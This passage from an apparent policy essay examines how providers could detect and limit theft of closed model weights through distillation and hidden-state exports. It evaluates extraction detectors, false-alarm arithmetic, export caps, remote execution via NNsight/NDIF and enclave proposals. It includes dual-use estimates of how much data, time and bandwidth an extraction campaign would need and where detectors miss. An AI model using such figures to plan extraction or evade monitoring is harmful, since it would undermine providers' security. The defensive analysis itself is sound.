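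Juuti and colleagues tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. It detected most attacks after 120 to 5,560 queries, with false-positive rates of 0 to 0.6 per cent. It missed one attack on the traffic-sign model at two of the three thresholds they report.

The false-positive rates came from 30 simulated clients, most of whom sent unrelated images. Clients that sent related images were falsely flagged more often. For example, a self-driving car approaching a sign takes a series of similar photographs, and these set off many false alarms at the most sensitive threshold. An interpretability researcher who sends dozens of prompts that differ by one word might also be falsely flagged.

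The method also works badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original procedure to language-model queries. The procedure raised alarms for 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, so its alarms did not help tell the two groups apart.

Liu and colleagues proposed comparing whole batches of queries instead. Their detector converts each query into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. It then compares a window of 1,500 new queries with a sample of honest ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

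MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the honest sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The result is near zero if both sets of queries come from the same distribution. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of honest users' queries with each other, so it doesn't need any examples of theft.

The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones. In one, the attacker explored a model's medical knowledge and the honest users asked it medical questions. The detector's false-positive rate was 0.3 per cent. It caught every window that consisted entirely of attack queries, 93.7 per cent of windows in which attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, and 59.0 per cent of those in which they made up a twentieth.

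Real traffic is less orderly, and can cause more false alarms than a detector's threshold is meant to allow. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested several detectors week by week on logs of real chats, with thresholds set for a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. MMD's actual rate was 11.6 per cent. Khilar's own detector, which looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar questions, stayed at 0.7 per cent.

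When tested on 17 later weeks not used in its design, a version of this monitor caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with about 2 per cent false alarms. This is a good result, but the campaign made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts in each test, far more than a provider would expect to face.

Honest users often look like a distillation campaign because they coordinate too. Students ask about the same homework, and companies send prompts from a shared template. Khilar simulated groups that were only evaluating the model with GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. These groups set off the detector in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks, about as often as distillation did. Khilar concludes that the detector picks up a coordinated change of topic rather than extraction itself. Interpretability researchers also run standard test sets through models, so they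 could set it off too.

Timing has a similar weakness. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector that uses only when requests start and finish, which can reveal that several accounts draw work from one shared program. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, it could often rank most of the others above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes. But a company that spreads its work over several accounts looks just like a campaign, and so would a research group.

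None of these studies tested requests for hidden states; their data were images, text prompts or timestamps. A provider could run MMD on a researcher's prompts, but it would have no large collection of ordinary activation research to compare them with. If one group studied deception and another studied arithmetic, each group's prompts would look unusual compared with the other's. Theoretical work by Karchmer (2023) also identifies limits on what any defence can guarantee by watching queries alone.

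### How often an alarm would be right

A detector with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong most of the time if thieves are rare. Let p be the share of accounts that belong to thieves, s the share of thieves that the detector catches, and f the share of honest accounts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is:

p·s / ( p·s + (1 − p)·f )

Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a thief and the detector catches 90 per cent of thieves. Out of 100,000 accounts, 100 would belong to thieves, and the detector would flag 90 of them. The number of honest accounts it flags depends on f.

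| False-positive rate | Thieves flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.3% | 90 | 300 | 23% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a flagged account is slightly more likely to belong to an honest user than to a thief. At 5 per cent, banning every flagged account would remove about 55 honest users for each thief.

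Published error rates cannot be used directly in this calculation, because they count different things. Anthropic's rate of below 0.1 per cent refers to single requests that its classifiers block by mistake. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and the errors were independent, an honest account making 1,000 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The rate of 0.3 per cent that Liu and colleagues measured applies to windows of 1,500 queries, and an active account could fill many such windows.

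Repeating a test has the same effect. If a provider checked every account once a week with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag about 5 per cent of honest accounts at least once in a year. Even if it caught every thief, fewer than 2 per cent of the accounts it flagged during the year would belong to thieves.

Khilar considers the same problem for groups of accounts that share software. If there is one honest group for each campaign, half of the alarms are correct. With ten honest groups, 9 per cent are correct, and with a hundred, 1 per cent. Khilar therefore recommends using timing only after other evidence has pointed to extraction.

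In a programme with 20 accounts, the percentages would be just as bad, but a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce only about one false alarm per round of testing. An automatic ban would nearly always remove an honest person, so talking to the flagged user is the better response.

One thief in 1,000 is an assumption. Nobody knows the true share among vetted researchers. It should be lower than among anonymous customers because of the vetting, but unusually valuable data might attract more thieves. The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on this share. If one of the 20 researchers were a thief, a flag from the detector with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would be correct 49 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent if one in 1,000 were.

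### Checking use against a research plan

A provider can change these odds before it runs any detector by asking each researcher for a written plan and comparing it with what they actually do. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that someone is a thief divided by the probability that they are not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if thief) / P(evidence if honest)

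Suppose, for illustration, that half of thieves depart sharply from their plan, for example by exporting ten times as much data as they said they would, and that 2 per cent of honest researchers do the same without asking first. A sharp departure then multiplies the odds that the researcher is a thief by 0.5 / 0.02 = 25. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 25 to 999, which is a probability of 2.4 per cent. If the researcher keeps to the plan, the odds fall by about half.

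The table combines this check with a detector that catches 90 per cent of thieves.

| Probability that the researcher is a thief | No plan | Use matches the plan | Use departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector runs | 0.10% | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| After a flag, 5% false-positive rate | 1.8% | 0.9% | 31% |
| After a flag, 0.1% false-positive rate | 47% | 31% | 96% |

When a researcher departs from the plan, even the poor detector gives a result worth following up. Without a detector, there is still a 98 per cent chance that a researcher who departs from the plan is honest. Research plans change for good reasons, so the sensible response is to ask for a new plan.

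The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the detector and the plan check both respond to large downloads, a single large download would count twice and the table would overstate the risk. A provider would do better to combine a check on volume with a check on the content of the prompts.

The provider can use a research plan to predict every feature in the comparison table, not just volume. Suppose a researcher proposes to train autoencoders on web text at three layers. The provider would expect requests for logits only in small tests, some interventions near the end of the project, and few prompts that resemble each other. If the researcher instead submitted millions of programming tasks and asked for logits on all of them, the total volume might match the plan while almost every other feature differed from it.

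The check is much weaker when the plan covers everything a thief would need. If the provider approves 8 billion tokens of reasoning text from three layers, an honest researcher and a thief could both follow the plan exactly. Requests that match the plan would then be about equally likely from either one, so they would hardly change the odds of theft.

For those projects, the provider has to question the plan before approving it, for example by asking for results from a small sample. A working autoencoder would confirm that the research is real, but would not rule out a second use of the same data.

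### Whether the provider would know in time

At 10 Gbit/s, transferring the data would take 3.8 days under the middle estimate for theft and 2.4 hours under the smallest. Khilar's query monitor examines a week of traffic at a time, so either transfer could finish before it produced a result.

Faster detection methods exist. Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying that it often bans distillation accounts in less than two hours. In two hours, the link could carry 9 TB of hidden states, which is only 2 per cent of the middle estimate but about four fifths of the smallest.

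A statistical test on the prompts could be faster still. Liu and colleagues used a window of 1,500 queries. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per query, one layer's hidden states for the whole window take up about 22 GB for a model of DeepSeek-V3's shape. The link takes 17 seconds to send them, so the computer could raise an alarm before even the smallest theft was 1 per cent complete.

Checking the alarms would be the slow part, since most would be false and someone would have to investigate each one. If an investigation took a day and the transfer continued meanwhile, another 108 TB would leave, about a quarter of the middle estimate and ten times the smallest. The provider could instead pause the account during the investigation. This would delay an honest researcher by a day, which is significant for a recording run like Goodfire's that takes only six hours. But the researcher could resume afterwards,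 whereas the provider couldn't recall hidden states it had already sent.

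## Export limits and research on the provider's machines

A provider that limits how much data a researcher can take away has less need to judge the researcher's intentions. At 10 Gbit/s, a terabyte transfers in 13 minutes, too fast for any investigation. A one-terabyte cap stops the transfer at that point whether or not anyone has noticed it. Researchers who need more data can run their code on the provider's machines and take away only the results.

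### How remote execution works

Academic researchers already work this way on open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a software library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs those experiments on large models.

An experiment starts on the researcher's own computer. In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and writes a few lines of code that strongly activate three neurons in one layer and save the model's output. NNsight records these lines as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph lists the operations and links them to the places in the model where they read or change a value. The researcher's computer then sends the graph and the prompt to NDIF.

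NDIF keeps the model loaded on its GPUs. If the model is as large as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF splits the weights across several groups of GPUs and sends each group the whole graph. As the model processes the prompt, the researcher's operations run between the model's own. NDIF then collects the values that the researcher marked with a save command, and the researcher's computer downloads them. In this example, the saved output shows that the model now continues the sentence with a word like "lie".

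Running the researcher's calculations on the provider's machines can greatly reduce the data that crosses the network. In a patching experiment, the researcher may want only the difference between two logits, which NDIF can calculate on its own machines. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, has to send the hidden states to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. The two systems ran at similar speeds when the researcher changed nothing, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

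The researcher chooses what to save, which could be one number or every hidden state. That is acceptable for open models, because anyone can download their weights. A company with a closed model would have to limit what researchers can save. NDIF prevents users from altering the shared model by letting them work on a copy of its weights. The company would also have to ensure that no experiment could save that copy.

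Some research services limit the size of results. Globus Compute, a general service for running code on remote computers, lets each function return at most 10 MB. For a model with the 405B shape, that holds the activations for about 300 tokens from one layer, or two tokens from all layers. This limit is meant to prevent overload. Because it applies to each function separately, it doesn't cap a project's total exports, as a limit against theft would have to.

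### What fits under one terabyte

Suppose that a provider allows each project to export 1 TB of hidden states at 16 bits per number. For the 405B shape, this allows:

1 TB ÷ 4.13 MB per token ≈ 242,000 tokens from all layers

1 TB ÷ 32.8 KB per token ≈ 30.5 million tokens from one layer

For a model with DeepSeek-V3's shape, the same cap allows activations from all layers for 1.1 million tokens, or from one layer for 70 million. The table applies the cap to the earlier research examples and theft estimates, using the 405B model's shape.

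| Project | Tokens | Layers | Data | Under 1 TB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering direction from 256 prompts | 256 | 126 | 1.1 GB | Yes |
| Patching with 1,000 statements | 20,000 | 126 | 83 GB | Yes |
| Small autoencoder study | 5 million | 1 | 164 GB | Yes |
| Probe that reads every token | 10 million | 1 | 328 GB | Yes |
| Minimum for solving for the weights | 196,608 | 126 | 812 GB | Yes |
| Autoencoder on 50 million tokens | 50 million | 1 | 1.6 TB | No |
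| Medium autoencoder study | 500 million | 1 | 16 TB | No |
| Smallest theft estimate | 1.5 billion | 1 | 49 TB | No |
| Typical Gemma Scope autoencoder | 8 billion | 1 | 262 TB | No |
| Largest theft estimate | 20 billion | 1 | 655 TB | No |

The cap therefore permits most probing, patching and steering but not the larger autoencoder projects. Training an autoencoder on 50 million tokens would exceed the cap for a model with the 405B shape but would need only 717 GB for one with DeepSeek-V3's shape. A provider with a very wide model might raise its cap slightly to allow studies of this size.

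One terabyte is also slightly more than the data for 12d tokens, the minimum found by counting equations. A cautious provider could cap exports at 400 GB, which is just below that minimum even if the thief exports the states at 8 bits. Every research project in the table that fits under 1 TB would also fit under 400 GB.

Copying a model's full range of abilities would take far more data than either cap allows. The smallest earlier estimate, for one layer of a model with DeepSeek-V3's shape at 8 bits, was 11 TB. The margin is much smaller for a single skill. If training on hidden states took half the 0.33 billion tokens used in the earlier mathematics run, the thief would need 1.2 TB for one layer at 8 bits.

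A closed model that shares an ancestor with an open one could be more exposed to activation-level distillation. The successful experiment on two closely related models used at most 16 million tokens. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's shape, the activations for that many tokens would take up 14 TB from all layers but 0.92 TB from four. The experiment matched every layer, so whether four would be enough is unknown. A provider whose model descends from an open one should probably set a lower export cap.

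The cap must also apply to total exports over the whole project. If the provider renewed a 1 TB allowance every month, an account could export enough data in 11 months for the smallest theft. Members of the same research group should share one allowance, since they could otherwise combine their exports.

### Why exported files need their own review

Researchers whose projects exceed the cap could train their autoencoders on the provider's machines and export only the finished weights. But a thief could train a student model there too. At 16 bits per weight, a student with 70 billion parameters is a 140 GB file, which would fit under a 1 TB cap even though its training data would far exceed it. NNsight supports training loops as well as simple measurements, so a provider that adopted a similar system would have to decide what researchers may train.

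File size can't distinguish a student from a research tool. A student with 2 billion parameters takes up 4 GB, about the same as the autoencoder with 131,000 features described earlier. The input a file needs is a more useful test. A student needs only text, while a probe, lens or autoencoder reads the teacher's hidden states and is therefore of little use to someone who no longer has access to the teacher.

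A reviewer could begin by comparing the file's structure with the research plan. A simple probe for one layer of width 7,168 has about 7,000 weights and takes 14 KB. A lens for the same layer has a square matrix of 51 million weights and takes about 103 MB. If a researcher who promised a probe tries to export several gigabytes, the reviewer should ask why. For files of the expected shape, the provider could run the researcher's training code again and compare the results. The results might not match exactly, because GPU calculations can vary slightly between runs.

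Training also leaves a record of the computation it used. At the GPU speed assumed earlier, training a 70B student on 10 billion tokens would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, not counting the teacher, while training the autoencoder on 8 billion tokens would take about 63 GPU-hours. An 8B student would take about 330 GPU-hours, so the difference is smaller for small students.

Some legitimate files would fail a test based on inputs. The models that describe hidden states or answer questions about them are language models themselves, so they can write text without the teacher. The provider could keep these models on its own machines and let researchers query them there. This would protect the teacher but prevent other groups from examining the models independently.

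A cap on bytes limits text even less. One terabyte holds 250 billion tokens of plain text, more than 12 times the highest estimate for copying ten broad skills by output distillation. All the text for the mathematics run would take about 1.3 GB. Some distillers also collect grades, and a million yes-or-no grades take up only 125 KB. A research programme therefore needs a separate limit on the number of text tokens and grades exported.

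*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models to test how much useful information a few bits can carry. The small model, Haiku, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The large model, Opus, answered them, and Haiku revised its work. On easier tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had first got wrong and a stronger model had got right. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 per cent of such problems.

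Haiku achieved most of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19 per cent of the problems on a school mathematics test, compared with 23 per cent with Opus's help. On a geometry test the figures were 28 and 37 per cent, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, so its answers did not depend only on its own ability. And solving one problem with help does not give Haiku a lasting skill. The experiment is weak evidence that someone could copy a model through a few bits, but it suggests that the useful part of an answer can be much smaller than its text.

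### What providers do now

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The limits restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, stealing them should produce unusual traffic that security systems can block. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights by sophisticated non-state attackers.

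Anthropic expected to eventually make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Work on the limits had already forced the company to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which helped it detect attacks. The announcement gives no figure for the limit, and Anthropic acknowledged in the accompanying report that the first version of the safeguards would almost certainly be imperfect. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* later listed preventing model theft among the areas where the company most needs to improve.

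A limit on a company's total outgoing traffic has to be high enough to let it serve its customers. At the 4 TB of text a day assumed earlier, the weights of a model with the 405B shape take up less data than five hours of traffic. Such a limit can slow a theft but probably can't prevent one unless the provider also detects it. A research programme is easier to protect, because the provider can set a separate allowance for each project.

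Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, propose tightening company-wide export limits by compressing the text that customers receive. They used a small model adapted to the topic to compress chat text to about 9 per cent of its original size without losing any of it. Weights are generally harder to compress. The researchers acknowledge that the same methods would let an attacker extract more information per bit.

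OpenAI also limits outbound data, a measure it lists with access controls and monitoring in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. More recently, the company has moved programs that run untrusted or AI-written code into stronger sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and, according to SecurityWeek, redrawn its network boundaries so that an attacker who compromises one such program can't reach the internet from there. An outside researcher's code would need similar isolation.

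*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, contains the most detailed proposal. It places interpretability research inside "weight enclaves", isolated networks that hold the models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the limit holds even if an attacker compromises the software. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media.

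The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and it calls for other controls where this isn't true. Large collections of hidden states are an exception, since they can be many times the size of the weights. If a provider set the outbound rate limit high enough to export such a collection, the weights could leave too. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only the necessary information, which is also how NDIF avoids large transfers.

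### What researchers would lose

Keeping research on the provider's machines makes it harder to repeat. Researchers who have stored hidden states can analyse them again years later, but those who rely on remote execution need the provider to keep the same model running. NNsight helps by letting researchers save, share and rerun an intervention graph, but only until the provider retires the model. Providers could reduce this problem by promising to keep research versions available for a fixed period.

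Recording activations can also affect results slightly. In tests by Yu and colleagues, capturing the hidden states between layers left the model's output identical to the last bit, but capturing queries or keys at 16-bit precision changed it slightly because the extra step prevented the software from combining some calculations. Researchers comparing results would therefore need to know how the provider recorded the activations.

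Privacy is a harder problem. A provider that runs and reviews researchers' code can see their unpublished ideas, and its own interpretability team may be working on the same question. If the provider exports hidden states instead, it sees the prompts and layers but not the later analysis. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams" of people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. A provider could have such a team review the code, though researchers would still have to trust the provider to keep the team separate.

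The provider would also gain more control over its critics. It could refuse an experiment, delay approval or end access after an embarrassing result. Reviewing exported files would let it see some findings before publication. Anthropic may have had a sound reason for its redactions in METR's assessment, for example, but readers could not judge the evidence it removed. An outside reviewer with authority to settle disputes would help, as would published rules and deadlines.

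Hosting a model continuously may also cost much more than running an occasional large experiment. The weights of a 405B-shaped model are too large for ten GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Two machines with eight GPUs each would cost about $420,000 a year at $3 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the 480 GPU-hours that Goodfire used to record 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 would cost about $1,440.

NDIF reduces this cost by letting many researchers share one loaded copy of a model. They can share it because intervention graphs keep their experiments separate. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Anthropic's internal research tool, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy. If 20 research groups used the 405B shape all year, one shared copy would cost about $420,000, while separate copies would cost about $8.4 million.

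### Vetted access and public hosting

Remote execution would still help many researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 61 per cent of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU. Much better open models were available, so secrecy was not the only obstacle. The researchers may have lacked the computers or engineering skills to run larger models, and a hosted service would provide both.

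Like Casper and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues favour access through the provider's servers or on site. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which concerns openly released models, suggests letting credentialed researchers download the weights of models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Downloads would solve most of the problems with reproducibility, privacy and provider control, but they would rely entirely on vetting, since a thief who passed would have the model itself. The paper also recommends sandboxes, in which researchers can use a model without receiving its weights.

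Public hosting would give the provider less control over who does research. NDIF is already publicly funded, with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, according to a listing by Granted AI. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois and is free to researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator. The National Science Foundation also runs the National AI Research Resource, which connects researchers with computing power and other resources from partners including OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA. GovExec (2026) reports that this programme, once due to expire in January 2026, is becoming permanent and has a new operations centre.

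However, NDIF hosts only open models. To offer a closed one, it would need a copy of the company's weights, which would give thieves a second place to steal them from. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that companies could instead adopt the system in their own products. The weights would then stay where they are, but the company would still control access.
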